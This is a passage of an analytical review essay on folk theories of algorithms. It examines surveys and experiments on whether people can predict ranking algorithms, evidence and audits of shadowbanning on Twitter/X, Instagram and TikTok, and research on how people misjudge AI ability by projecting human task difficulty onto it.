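A bigger problem with the answer key is that one of its answers no longer holds for every algorithm. Zarouali and colleagues marked as false the statement that algorithms reason as well as humans, because algorithms could not make critical decisions, handle unforeseen situations, make value judgments or be creative. That was a fair description of the software that recommended news articles in 2019, but not of the best language models of 2026, which reason better than most people on many kinds of problem,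 though they still make some mistakes that few people would. Someone who says today that algorithms reason as well as humans is right about some systems and tasks and wrong about others. Three other answers are as sound now as they were in 2019: people still design algorithms, choose the data and decide where to use them; bias still enters through those choices; and no technology solves every problem in society.

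The justification for the key also confused how algorithms reason with how well they reason. Zarouali and colleagues cited scholars who argue that algorithms do not work like human brains and cannot yet reason in the same way. But the statement was about the level of reasoning, and a machine can reach the same level in a different way. For example, a person and a language model can agree on whether a post is about politics even though, as Popowski and colleagues put it, the model relies on hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers and the person on a brain.

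The statement about jobs was a forecast, so nobody could have marked it true or false in 2019. Zarouali and colleagues argued that algorithms were more likely to support journalists than to replace them, and that editors and journalists were not worried. But they also accepted that some tasks, and even whole professions, might disappear from newsrooms. That comes close to agreeing with the 64% if "replace human workers" means replacing some of them, and even a forecast that all of them will be replaced could still come true in 2040. Zarouali and colleagues acknowledged that the beliefs they called misconceptions "might not necessarily be misconceptions in the future".

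Leaving out the two doubtful statements, whose answers in the key are now dated, changes the overall error rate but not the pattern. On the remaining three, people were wrong 50% of the time on average, the same rate as random guessing. Those with lower education were wrong 63% of the time and those with higher education 32%, so the more educated respondents did know more.

A belief about what an algorithm can do can be marked right or wrong only against what a particular system could do at a particular time. A survey statement would therefore need to name the system, the task, the standard and the date, as in "In July 2019, the software recommending articles on this Dutch news site could tell a sound argument from a bad one as well as the average reader." Without those details, a survey repeated every few years would give misleading results. If algorithms became better at reasoning and more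 people came to believe they can reason as a result, scoring answers with the old key would make the public appear more ignorant. Misconceptions about chatbots are hard to identify for the same reason, since each new model can do things the last one could not.

### Can people predict what an algorithm will do?

Popowski and colleagues got around the missing answer key by building the algorithms themselves. They wanted to know when people can predict what an algorithm will do, and they proposed that three conditions have to hold together:

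- **Available:** what the algorithm looks for comes readily to mind. Every post displays its likes, so people think of likes, but hardly anyone thinks of counting commas.
- **Compact:** people can treat it as a single idea. Upvotes minus downvotes is compact, but likes minus twenty times the retweets, divided by views, is not.
- **Aligned:** a person who applies the idea gets the same results as the software. People and a good classifier mostly agree on which posts are extremely abusive, but if the software makes many mistakes, the results diverge. The word has nothing to do here with whether an AI system shares human values.

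People use a mental model to predict what an algorithm will do. To predict correctly, they have to notice what matters, combine it into an idea they can remember, and apply that idea to a new case. Popowski and colleagues claim that these three steps are enough, however complicated the software is inside.

They tested this on 1,250 Americans, about 50 for each of 25 ranking algorithms. Each participant saw a feed of political posts from Twitter/X, with six posts that the algorithm ranked very high and six that it ranked very low, and could ask for more. After studying the feed for at least a minute, the participant practised on ten pairs of new posts, choosing the one the algorithm would rank higher and learning each time whether the choice was right. The participant then judged 30 more pairs without feedback. A person who guessed would get about half right. Participants earned five dollars,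 plus ten cents for each correct answer beyond the fifteenth.

The researchers had sorted the 25 algorithms beforehand by which conditions they met. Accuracy averaged 85% for the five that met all three and 54% for the others. The least predictable algorithm that met all three reached 79.6%, while the most predictable of the rest reached 61.6%. Meeting only one or two conditions did not clearly improve accuracy. In the statistical model, meeting all three multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about six, beyond the effects of the conditions singly or in pairs.

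Participants sometimes predicted complicated software better than simple software. In one ranking, GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, scored each post for the quality of its writing. Nobody can trace how the model arrives at a score, but most people can recognize good writing, and participants predicted the ranking correctly about 80% of the time or more. Another ranking simply counted first-person pronouns such as "I" and "we". Participants predicted it correctly no more than about 60% of the time because it did not occur to them to look at the pronouns, which were visible in the posts.

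People looked instead for what they knew from real social media. Among those whose algorithm did not use likes, replies, retweets or views, 44% thought it did. Other common wrong guesses were the time of posting (19%) and political leaning (17%). When the practice questions contradicted a guess, more than 50 participants added factors to it instead of dropping it. One began with the time of posting, then added replies, retweets and likes. These participants seldom said how the factors combined, so their theories were hard to refute, because some combination would fit almost anything. Such theories resemble DeVito's mechanistic fragments.

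The experiment made prediction easier than it is in real life. Each pair contained one post from the top eighth of the ranking and one from the bottom eighth. All the posts were about politics, so differences in tone or quality stood out. The algorithms never changed and, unlike most real feeds, didn't adapt to the individual user. We therefore can't infer much from the 85% figure about how well people understand TikTok or Facebook. If the theory is right, people should be bad at predicting what those sites will show. They have heard that the sites reward engagement, but each site measures engagement with its own mixture of signals, which users cannot reproduce.

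There is also some reason for caution about the theory itself, because the researchers judged for themselves which conditions each algorithm met. In an earlier version of the study, participants did better than chance at predicting a ranking by likes divided by views, although the theory predicted they could not. Popowski and colleagues found that people had succeeded by using other features that happened to correlate with this ratio, and accuracy fell in a follow-up with posts chosen to avoid such coincidences. They then left that algorithm and two others out of the final experiment because all three were hard to classify. They reported all of this, and the gap between 85% and 54% is too large for three algorithms to explain. But a test by other researchers, with algorithms that Popowski and colleagues had not picked, would be more convincing.

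### What makes a theory correct

Researchers judge folk theories by at least three standards, and the same theory can meet one and fail another. Zarouali and colleagues compare beliefs with the facts and want schools and the media to correct the false ones. Their reasons are largely political, since someone who thinks algorithms are neutral and free of human influence has no reason to ask who built a system or to hold that company responsible for the results. Comparison with the facts is the right standard for beliefs like these, but it works less well for the secret details of a commercial feed, especially when users suspect the company of hiding their posts without telling them.

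Popowski and colleagues test mental models in the usual way, by asking only whether a person can predict what the system does. Prediction is easy to measure, but people can predict well with a wrong theory. One participant nearly always put the shorter post on top and got 87% right, although the algorithm she was predicting combined likes, retweets and views and did not use length. Two others got nearly perfect scores by ranking posts that were 15, 16 or 17 days old lower, when the algorithm was counting first-person pronouns. In all, 8% of participants reached at least 80% accuracy with a theory that had little or nothing to do with the real ranking. Their rules worked because of chance patterns in one collection of posts and could fail on another.

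*Practical knowledge of algorithms* (Cotter, 2022), a study of the leftist online community BreadTube, distinguishes knowing that an algorithm does a certain thing from knowing how to get something done where algorithms operate. This practical knowledge also depends on a person's social world and how people there talk, so two communities on the same platform may know different things. For the LGBTQ+ users in DeVito's study, a mistake about who will see a post can lead to harassment or physical threats, so a rough theory that prevents that mistake is more useful than an accurate account of the code.

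*Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2024), a study of fans who coordinate their activity to influence platforms, acknowledges that folk theories are often not entirely accurate but argues that users can make them more reliable by testing them. How much the theories improve depends on the tests, and a before-and-after comparison like Maya's helps little.

Judging a folk theory by whether people can act on it can be stricter than judging it by whether it predicts what they will see. Suppose someone had noticed the link between a post's age and its rank and wanted to move their own post to the top. Publishing it on a different day would not help, because the algorithm counted only pronouns. They would have to write "I" more often, which their theory gave them no reason to do. Popowski and colleagues did not test this, but they suggest that future experiments ask whether people can change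 a post so that it ranks higher. A coincidental correlation can be enough for a reader who only wants to know what will appear in a feed, but a creator who depends on the feed for income needs to know what causes a post to rise.

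## Shadowbanning: what users believed and what platforms did

A platform shadowbans a user when it limits who can see their posts without telling them. People with opposing politics believe that platforms do this to them. *An end to shadow banning* (Leerssen, 2023) lists US conservatives, sex workers, LGBTQ+ users and climate activists among the groups that accuse platforms of it. *Pro-Abortion, Anti-Abortion Activists Have One Thing in Common* (Tech Policy Press) describes research in which activists on both sides of the abortion debate suspected platforms of suppressing them for ideological reasons. Both sides could be right that they were suppressed but wrong about the reason, if a platform limited every post about abortion regardless of the opinion expressed.

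### Two meanings of one word

The word "shadowbanning" dates from 2001, when it described a trick used on web forums. Moderators hid a person's posts from everyone else, and the person kept posting without knowing. Most people now use the word more broadly. Leerssen explains that it usually refers to milder measures, such as leaving an account out of search results or placing its posts lower in other people's feeds.

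A company can therefore truthfully deny shadowbanning in the narrow sense while doing it in the broad sense. In 2018, US conservatives complained that prominent Republicans were missing from Twitter's drop-down search suggestions. Twitter replied that it did not shadowban, which it defined as deliberately hiding a person's posts from all other users without that person's knowledge. Followers of an account missing from the suggestions could still read its posts, so the complaint and the denial could both be true. Twitter also attributed some of the restrictions to bugs, which fell outside its definition because they were not deliberate.

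| What happens | Narrow sense | Broad sense |
|---|---|---|
| Only the author can see the post, and the author does not know | Shadowban | Shadowban |
| Followers can see the post, but search secretly leaves it out | No | Shadowban |
| The platform tells the author that it will not recommend the post | No | No |
| The post ranks low because the system expects few people to click on it | No | Disputed |

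The last row causes the most confusion, because every ranking puts some posts below others. Leerssen suggests counting a post as demoted only if the platform first scores it by how much interest it is likely to attract and then lowers that score, which separates a penalty from ordinary unpopularity. Leerssen acknowledges that this definition doesn't cover everything users complain about, since a company could also design the basic score so that a whole category of posts does badly.

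### What users can see from outside

In a representative US survey by Nicholas (2022), people most often diagnosed their own shadowban by noticing a drop in engagement (44%), followed by looking for their posts from a second account (42%). *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026), which reports these figures, adds that users in interview studies treated gaps in views between similar posts as definitive proof of a shadowban.

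Looking from a second account is the better method when a platform has removed something completely. If an account does not appear in a search for its exact name, something is wrong. The method works badly for posts that a platform has ranked lower, because feeds differ and a post can be missing from one for many reasons.

A drop in views is weaker evidence of shadowbanning. The platform may have penalised the account, or it may have changed its ranking for everybody. The posts may have become less interesting, or competing posts may have become more interesting. A technical fault may have stopped some posts from spreading, or the earlier posts may have done unusually well by chance. Most platforms show users little more than total views and reactions, and users cannot tell these causes apart from the totals alone. A steady count does not rule out a penalty either, because, as Leerssen points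 out, a platform could lower an account's ranking gradually so that its owner never notices a sudden fall.

### What the audits of Twitter found

Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020), in *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, tested Twitter's claim that the restrictions were bugs. In April 2020 their program visited more than 2.5 million profiles and checked each one for three restrictions:

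- **Suggestion ban:** Twitter never suggests the account when someone types in the search bar or mentions people in a post.
- **Search ban:** the account does not appear in search results, even for its exact name.
- **Ghost ban:** other people see a notice that the tweet is unavailable.

The program checked whether things were plainly present or missing, so it should not have flagged accounts with normal visibility. It could easily have missed subtler restrictions, such as a lower ranking in the feed.

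In the sampled networks of accounts around randomly chosen users, 2.34% of accounts had at least one restriction, compared with 0.50% in those around members of the French parliament. Restricted accounts were also clustered. In one network of 703 accounts, 45% were restricted, which would be practically impossible if a bug had hit each account independently at the overall rate. Among accounts linked by a reply or retweet to a restricted account, 9.3% were restricted, about four times the overall rate.

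Le Merrer and colleagues concluded that the bug explanation was statistically unlikely, but they ruled out only a bug that strikes at random, and many bugs do not. A spam filter that mistook a certain style of conversation for spam would also affect clusters of people who talk to one another. The clusters show that something systematic was hiding these accounts, but not that Twitter intended it. Still, a user who noticed that an account had vanished from search was right about that, whatever the cause.

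Restrictions of this kind were uncommon. EastMojo's *What is shadowbanning* (2022) reports studies that found at least one shadowban on 3% to 6.2% of the Twitter accounts they sampled. Shadowbans were more likely for new accounts with few followers, accounts that behaved like bots and accounts that used offensive language. Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes (2023), whose work Ibrahim and Girmay summarise, repeatedly tested about 25,000 US accounts and also found shadowbans rare and concentrated among bot-like accounts, so an ordinary user who blames a search ban for every week of low engagement will usually be wrong.

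### What came out from inside the companies

According to *Revealing The Secret Power* (2024), journalists reported that both Twitter and Facebook had internal mechanisms to make some content less visible without telling users. Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in 2022, claimed that the "Twitter Files", internal records released to selected journalists, showed that the company had penalised conservative views. In 2024 the company began to acknowledge in its terms of service that it limits visibility.

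Internal records can prove that Twitter restricted accounts, but proving that it was biased against conservatives also requires counting the other accounts it restricted and comparing what they had posted. One broader measurement suggests the opposite bias. Ibrahim and Girmay recount that Huszár and colleagues (2022) used a group of users whom Twitter had randomly kept out of its algorithmic ranking, and estimated that the ranking amplified right-leaning content in six of the seven countries they studied. This does not refute every individual complaint, because a ranking can favour right-leaning content on average while staff or filters restrict particular conservatives.

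Other platforms besides Twitter also reduced the visibility of content. *Do Not Recommend* (Gillespie, 2022) describes this as a widespread practice that some platforms had never publicly acknowledged and others discussed only guardedly. In 2020, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said that "Shadowbanning is not a thing" (quoted in *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech’s Big Problem*).

Instagram has since told at least one user that it was restricting her. Nadja Glatt runs an account for Omas gegen Rechts ("Grannies against the Right"), a German protest movement. She told ver.di publik's *Im Schatten der Algorithmen* (2026) that she had been almost invisible for nine months, and that a notice said Instagram would not show her account to strangers because she had broken its community standards. Instagram never told her which posts had broken them, and she says it did not answer her many complaints. Because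 Instagram notified her, this is not strictly a shadowban, even in the broad sense, but the notice confirms a restriction that a drop in views could only have suggested.

Glatt suspects that her posts against right-wing extremism and for abortion rights set off the restriction. But she also says that right-wing users flooded her comments from large numbers of fake accounts, hoping the algorithm would wrongly flag her account for breaking the rules. Instagram could therefore have restricted her because of what other people wrote under her posts rather than what she posted. Her following grew from 30,500 in July 2024 to more than 116,000, partly because she publicly asked followers to share her posts whenever she was restricted, so no one could have detected a problem from her follower count alone.

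### Gaslighting or folklore

For *Shadowbanning is not a thing* (2021), Cotter interviewed 17 Instagram influencers and studied what people in their community wrote about shadowbanning online. She uses the term "black box gaslighting" for the way a platform's denials can make users doubt what they have correctly observed and make sound criticism look foolish, because people assume that the platform knows its own algorithm. A platform can have this effect without lying. According to Leerssen, Cotter found that Instagram avoided obvious falsehoods but left out information that would have made its statements clearer, such as a consistent definition of shadowbanning.

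In *The shadow banning controversy*, Savolainen (2022) treats talk of shadowbanning as algorithmic folklore, beliefs and stories about moderation that people pass on informally and that may conflict with official accounts. She calls shadowbanning "potentially non-existing" and uses discussions of it to study how platforms govern their users. Such folklore can be true or false. A warning about a forbidden hashtag may come from a real discovery or from a coincidence that hundreds of people have repeated.

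Cotter's reading fits the disputes over Twitter's search suggestions well. Users had noticed a real restriction, only the company could explain it, and the company answered a narrower question than the one they asked. But her argument gives users a reason to distrust a denial, not to believe a particular accusation.

In her dissertation, *Who is the algorithm* (2023), Savolainen argues that no single person or organisation controls, or necessarily even knows, all the rules in an algorithmic system that keeps changing as people use it. A spokesperson could therefore sincerely deny a restriction that a filter was applying. Calling this "gaslighting" would be unfair to the spokesperson, though the user would be just as misled. Savolainen adds that users are often among the first to notice what such systems do, so a company that dismisses their folklore may be ignoring early reports of its own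 faults.

### What X now shows its users

On 13 August 2026, X (formerly Twitter) published more of the code that affects which posts appear in its For You feed. It also began testing a page called Under the Hood, which shows users the labels on their accounts or posts that might limit visibility. X said in its announcement that it wanted users to be able to check whether it was holding back their posts (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*).

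The first version was hard to use. Begeek's *Les shadowbans de X deviennent plus visibles, sans vraiment devenir plus clairs* (2026) reports that testers could download a raw data file with totals for the past month, but the file did not identify individual posts. One tester learned that two posts had adult content labels, which hid them from minors and others. The published code also contains labels for spam, violence, impersonation and hateful content. A "civic integrity" label can confine a post to its author's profile after a user reports it. This is close to the old, narrow kind of shadowban, though X says it reserves the label for critical cases.

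In September X updated the page to show whether it had withheld any posts in a country after a legal demand, and in which country, as Hutchinson reported in *X shares more insight into penalties impacting post reach* (2026). On 30 October it added a list of the individual posts that carry a label. According to popculturenews' *X now lets users see which posts were shadowbanned* (2026), both free and paid accounts can use the page if they are at least a year old and published at least ten posts in the previous month. New accounts therefore cannot check for restrictions, although the earlier research found them to be among the most likely to face them.

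The page also lists individual posts only when fewer than 5% of an account's posts carry a given label. Someone with 100 posts can see which ones were labelled if there are four or fewer, but sees only the total if there are five or more. X may want to keep spammers from learning how to avoid its filters, but the rule can also keep honest users whose posts the filters repeatedly mislabel from finding out which ones were restricted.

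A post can also do badly without any label because the ranking system predicts little interest in it. X has not published the code for advertising or for systems outside the For You feed, and it admits to withholding some details to prevent manipulation. A clean report therefore rules out only the restrictions that the page covers, and only if X reports them accurately. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, questions whether publishing part of the code brings clarity, partly because the role of X's AI model, Grok, in choosing posts is unclear.

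Published code can also lead to false theories. When Twitter released code in 2023, some readers thought they had found a rule that pushed down tweets about Ukraine. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* explains that the political scientist Solomon Messing found that the code belonged to Spaces, Twitter's live audio product, and did not affect ordinary tweets in the main feed. Publishing the code also made the mistake easier for people outside the company to correct.

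### Protest posts in India

In July 2026, users, journalists and civil society groups in India reported that platforms seemed to be suppressing posts about the Cockroach Janta Party protests. SFLC.in, an Indian digital rights group, called the reasons "unclear" in its *Statement on Reports of Shadow Banning* (2026).

Several explanations would fit such reports. The government could have demanded restrictions, or a platform could have limited political posts on its own. A spam filter could have reacted to thousands of people posting similar slogans at once, or viewers could have lost interest after the first few days. Who was responsible matters as much as whether views fell, because protesters would need to complain to the government if it demanded the restrictions, and to the platform if its own decision or spam filter caused the drop. X's page can now show the effects of a legal demand,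 but the feature arrived in September and covers only the previous month, too late for posts from July.

### TikTok under new owners

In January 2026, soon after new owners took over TikTok's US business, users reported that the app was censoring their posts. The company blamed a technical failure, which it traced to a power outage at a data centre. The timing seemed suspicious but is weak evidence of censorship, because an outage can happen in any week.

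If an outage was the cause, it should have affected cooking videos as well as political ones, and the trouble should have ended once the servers recovered. The complaints alone could not show whether this happened, because people whose political videos failed had a reason to suspect censorship and say so, while people whose cooking videos failed probably blamed the app. A proper test would compare political and non-political uploads from the same hours and places. Even proof of an outage would not rule out censorship during the same period.

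Ibrahim and Girmay later looked for political suppression on TikTok, but their data cover only 3 to 28 April, so they cannot establish what happened in January. They recorded hourly views of 2,753 videos from 67 accounts that took opposing sides on US immigration enforcement, Donald Trump, or Israel and Palestine. When they pooled the hourly records, the differences in views per follower between the two sides seemed too large to be due to chance, with probabilities below 1 in 10<sup>140</sup>.

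The result was spurious because the analysis treated hourly records of the same video as separate evidence, even though a video's view count barely changes from one hour to the next. The researchers then randomly reassigned accounts to political sides, which removed any real effect of politics. Pooling the records still produced a significant difference 95% of the time, while counting each account once did so about 4% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

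Counted that way, the real data showed no significant difference in reach on any topic. The apparent gap over Israel and Palestine also had other explanations. Having more followers lowers views per follower, and the typical pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the typical pro-Israeli one. It also posted mostly in Arabic. Anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian videos did get more likes, shares and saves per view than videos from the opposing side.

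Ibrahim and Girmay overstate their result when they say that they can rule out moderate to large suppression. They estimate that a randomly chosen pro-Trump account has greater reach than a randomly chosen anti-Trump account about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The margin of error extends to about 75%, which would be a serious disadvantage for Trump's critics. The immigration comparison had only 11 accounts, so it can show very little. Because the study compared opposing sides, it could not detect a penalty on all political videos. The study does refute the dramatic pooled result, and it makes extreme one-sided suppression unlikely among these accounts.

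### How to tell a true suspicion from a false one

People can test a suspicion better by asking what else each explanation predicts than by looking harder at the drop in views.

| Explanation | What else should be true | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | The platform's records contain a restriction, and the drop begins when it does | The platform, or the user if a status page covers it |
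| Ranking change | Many similar accounts rise or fall at the same time | Creators who share all their figures |
| Weaker posts | People who see the posts watch less of them or react less often | The user, if the platform provides the data |
| Technical fault | Posts on unrelated subjects fail too, and recover after the repair | The platform, and partly a large group of users |
| Chance | Later posts return to the usual range with no change in approach | Anyone willing to wait |

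More than one row can apply. A penalty that shows posts only to existing followers may also change how often viewers react, so even good viewing data can mislead.

Showing that a platform penalises an opinion is harder than showing that it restricted someone. Ibrahim and Girmay recommend choosing the method of analysis in advance, using accounts as the unit of analysis when comparing sides, and allowing for differences in audience size, language and the age of posts. The best evidence would be an experiment inside the platform that switched off a suspected rule for a random group of posts. Outsiders can't run one, and they have also lost some of their data because Twitter's main channel for giving researchers view counts is now mostly closed.

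The law can help with individual cases. Leerssen reads the European Union's Digital Services Act as in effect banning shadowbanning, with limited exceptions, because platforms must tell users when they restrict a post's visibility. But Glatt already knows that Instagram restricted her. To find out whether her politics were the reason, she would need to know which posts it objected to and whether it treated similar posts by people with other views the same way.

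## How people judge a machine's ability by human standards

Users who give work to an AI system have to guess what it can do, and they tend to start from what a person could do. Anyone who can pass a business school exam can count the letters in a word, so people were surprised when ChatGPT passed an operations management exam but miscounted the r's in "strawberry". Researchers call this uneven pattern of ability a jagged frontier. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) adds that small changes in wording or format can turn a success into a failure, so a system can be very good on average and still be hard to use well.

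### Why an easy mistake looks damning

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) model human projection mathematically. They base the model on school testing, where a student's chance of getting a question right rises with ability and falls with difficulty. They assume that people apply the same rule to an AI system and judge a task's difficulty by how hard it would be for a human.

Suppose an observer thinks an agent, human or machine, is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong agent passes easy tasks 95% of the time and hard tasks 50% of the time. A weak agent passes them 60% and 10% of the time. Out of 100 strong and 100 weak agents, 5 strong and 40 weak agents will fail an easy task. An observer who sees such a failure should put the chance that the agent is strong at 5 in 45, or 11%. On a hard task, 50 strong and 90 weak agents will fail, so the chance is 50 in 140,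 or 36%.

| What the observer sees | Chance that the agent is strong | Chance that it passes a new hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 30% |
| It passes an easy task | 61% | 35% |
| It passes a hard task | 83% | 43% |
| It fails a hard task | 36% | 24% |
| It fails an easy task | 11% | 14% |

Failing an easy task most damages people's view of an agent's ability because strong agents hardly ever do it, and passing a hard one impresses them because weak agents rarely manage it. The model needs two conditions to produce this pattern. Strong agents' relative advantage in passing must be larger on hard tasks (here 5 to 1) than on easy ones (about 1.6 to 1). The failure rates of strong and weak agents must also be relatively closer on hard tasks (50% and 90%) than on easy ones (5% and 40%). Dreyfuss and Raux print the inequality for failures backwards, but their predictions follow from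 the version given here.

This reasoning is sound for people, but it misleads when a machine's errors do not depend on how hard people find a task. Suppose such a machine is equally likely to be strong, passing 80% of tasks, or weak, passing 40%. Any failure should lower the chance that it is strong from 50% to 25%. Someone who judges it as they would a person lowers that chance too far after it fails an easy task, to 11%, and not far enough after it fails a hard one, to 36%. Their error about the next task can be much larger. After the machine fails an easy task, they give it a 14% chance of passing a hard one, when the correct figure is 50%.

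People may project only partly. In the model, the difficulty a person imagines for the machine is a weighted average:

perceived difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the machine

The weight λ (lambda) runs from 0, for no projection, to 1, for full projection. Dreyfuss and Raux derive this formula by supposing that a person starts from how hard a task is for humans and adjusts that estimate using what they know about the machine. The less reliable that knowledge is, the larger λ should be. Dreyfuss and Raux therefore don't call projection a bias. A typical user doesn't know what developers trained a system on, so human difficulty may be the best available starting point.

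A single failure is weak evidence that an ability is missing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies an old distinction from cognitive science between competence (an underlying capacity) and performance (how that capacity shows on one occasion). A confusingly worded question may cause a child to fail a test of whether she understands that other people can hold false beliefs. The format of a prompt can cause a language model to fail in a similar way.

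### Predicting ChatGPT's school mathematics

To test the model, Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test, ranging from fourth grade to high school, and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adult volunteers who got it wrong. They gave the same problems to ChatGPT 3.5 in August 2023. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, but it failed roughly one problem in five at every level of difficulty, including the problems that almost everybody solved.

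A group of 911 people predicted ChatGPT's answers, and 222 others predicted those of a randomly chosen person. Each participant tried ten problems and estimated the percentage chance that ChatGPT or the other person had got each one right. More accurate predictions earned more money. The average prediction was 80% for ChatGPT and 64% for the person. For every 10-point rise in the share of people who failed a problem, predictions fell by about 3 points for ChatGPT and nearly 7 for the person, but ChatGPT's actual results did not fall at all. People gave ChatGPT a chance of about 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, overrating it on easy problems and underrating it on hard ones.

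The smaller drop for ChatGPT may partly reflect a belief that machines are good at mathematics. Dreyfuss and Raux looked separately at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people. As tasks got harder, these participants' predictions about people fell at almost the same rate as predictions about ChatGPT. Participants seem to have expected about as much from ChatGPT as from a very able human.

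Dreyfuss and Raux also showed about 800 people one of ChatGPT's real answers and asked them to revise a prediction about a different, hard problem. They estimated that a success on a hard problem raised predictions by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one, and that a failure on an easy problem lowered them by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. They suggest that the second effect may have been smaller because people also reason directly from one task to similar ones, which would make a failure on an easy problem seem less relevant to a hard one.

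ChatGPT 3.5 is long outdated, and its score is not evidence about current models. The finding is about how people predicted its performance. They relied on how hard the problems were for humans, which did not indicate how well the system would do. The experiment may have encouraged this, because participants had just tried each problem themselves and knew how hard it had felt.

### Morgan and the black box

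The model also predicts that people will make all-or-nothing decisions about using AI. If a firm finds that an AI system does better than its staff on hard work, managers who think of ability as a single quantity will conclude that it must be better at the easy work too. If they never try the system, they will see no results that could change their minds. Under full projection, using AI for only one kind of work is never a stable outcome, even when it is most profitable.

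In August 2024, Dreyfuss and Raux had participants choose 60 times whether a human or an AI system should solve a mathematics problem, and told them each time whether their choice had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easier problems and 23% of the harder ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. Each participant then decided who should solve ten more problems of each kind. The best decision was to give the easier ones to humans and the harder ones to the AI.

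Fifty-nine participants used an AI called "Morgan", which had a humanlike logo and sample answers that appeared on the screen as if someone were typing them. The other 58 used the same AI, presented as an impersonal "black box". In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI both kinds of problem, compared with 15% in the black box group. The share who made the best decision was 55% with Morgan and 73% with the black box.

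In an earlier sample of 309 people, the neutral presentation also reduced the number who gave the AI everything, but it did not increase the number who made the best decision. Dreyfuss and Raux found signs that many participants had misjudged which problems people found harder, so they labelled the two kinds "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample. The correction was sensible, but the evidence for better decisions comes from only 117 people and from a change made after a disappointing result.

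Giving Morgan every problem reduced the expected score only modestly. On 20 problems, the AI alone would average 13.2 correct answers, compared with 14.4 for the best division of labour and 10.1 for humans alone. Luck could also mislead a careful participant, since someone who tried both on 15 of the easier problems would see the AI do at least as well as the humans about three times in ten. But both groups faced the same odds, so luck does not explain why the mistake was more common with Morgan. The neutral presentation also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, but a difference between the groups remained after Dreyfuss and Raux allowed for that. They changed the name, logo, typing effect and wording together, so the experiment cannot show which change mattered.

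*Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) also links humanlike design to misjudged ability, citing findings that people automatically expect a humanlike interface to be better at tasks suited to human intelligence. It describes a tendency to decide that a language model either can or cannot do something, which resembles the all-or-nothing choices in the experiment.

### Strange answers to parents' questions

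In their third experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux looked at how odd a mistake seemed instead of how easy the task was. They used Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches a user's question to answers that people have already checked, so when it goes wrong, it usually gives good advice about something else.

The 905 participants, all parents or expectant parents, each read five real exchanges with Dewey, three with useful answers followed by two with useless ones. One group saw useless answers that a reasonable person might have given after misunderstanding the question, while the other saw stranger ones. For example, when a parent asked which brand of car seat to buy, the first group saw advice on where in the car to install the seat, and the second saw advice on the best brand of baby food. Other parents had rated the paired answers as equally useless.

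Confidence fell in both groups after the bad answers. The drop in Dewey's expected accuracy was 80% larger in the group that saw the stranger mistakes, and the drop in trust was 75% larger. At the end, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles. Among those who had seen the more reasonable mistakes, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen the stranger ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% and 1.3% used it, respectively, which is only about 15 and 6 people.

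Dreyfuss and Raux argue that a strange mistake is weak evidence about Dewey's quality, because the software measures the similarity of texts differently from people and most of its answers are very useful. They are mostly right, although a strange match could still be a sign that the matching is crude. Strange mistakes also have the advantage of being easier to notice, which the experiment did not measure. A parent who asks about car seats and reads about baby food knows at once that something has gone wrong, but could more easily follow a plausible wrong answer by accident.

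### When easy errors made little difference

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected to confirm that an AI's mistakes on easy tasks put people off more than its mistakes on hard ones. They registered their predictions before collecting data from 577 American adults. Each participant watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, ranging from three boxes in a row to seven boxes in a more complicated layout. The researchers planted one, three or five errors in either the simplest diagrams or the most complex.

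Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success would earn them 50 cents. The computer drew a random price, and participants who bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Since the bid did not set the price, people had no reason to bid less than they thought using the tool was worth.

More errors led to lower bids, as earlier work on forecasting tools would suggest. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. The complexity of the diagrams on which the errors occurred made little difference. People bid an average of 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 after errors on complex ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

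The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In the mathematics experiment, failure on an easy problem lowered the expected chance of success by about 5 percentage points more than failure on a hard one. With a prize of 50 cents, that difference is worth 2.5 cents. Anthis and colleagues estimated the gap between their two groups at about 1 cent, with a margin of error that extends to roughly 3 cents. Their experiment therefore makes a large effect unlikely but could have missed one as small as the one Dreyfuss and Raux found. Two additional errors lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents, so an effect that small would still matter.

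The diagrams may also have differed too little in difficulty. In the worked example, suppose hard tasks were only slightly harder than easy ones, so strong agents passed 90% of them and weak agents 50%. A failure on a hard task would then cut the chance that the agent is strong to 17% instead of 36%, close to the 11% after an easy failure. The gap in difficulty between a diagram with three boxes and one with seven is probably smaller than the gap between grade school and high school mathematics.

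Another explanation, Anthis and colleagues suggest, is that people may not mind an odd pattern of errors if they can learn it. People readily use calculators for arithmetic, even though a calculator's abilities are very different from a person's. In this experiment the errors were easy to learn because they all fell at one end of the scale, and participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty or in reverse. Someone who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams could have bid less for those and more for complex ones, and the average of all their bids would not show the change.

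Beliefs and bids may also respond differently to errors. In survey answers, errors on simple diagrams did more to lower people's expectations of how useful AI would be, though the result was only just statistically significant. But parents who saw strange answers changed both their beliefs and their behaviour, so a general gap between the two cannot be the whole explanation.

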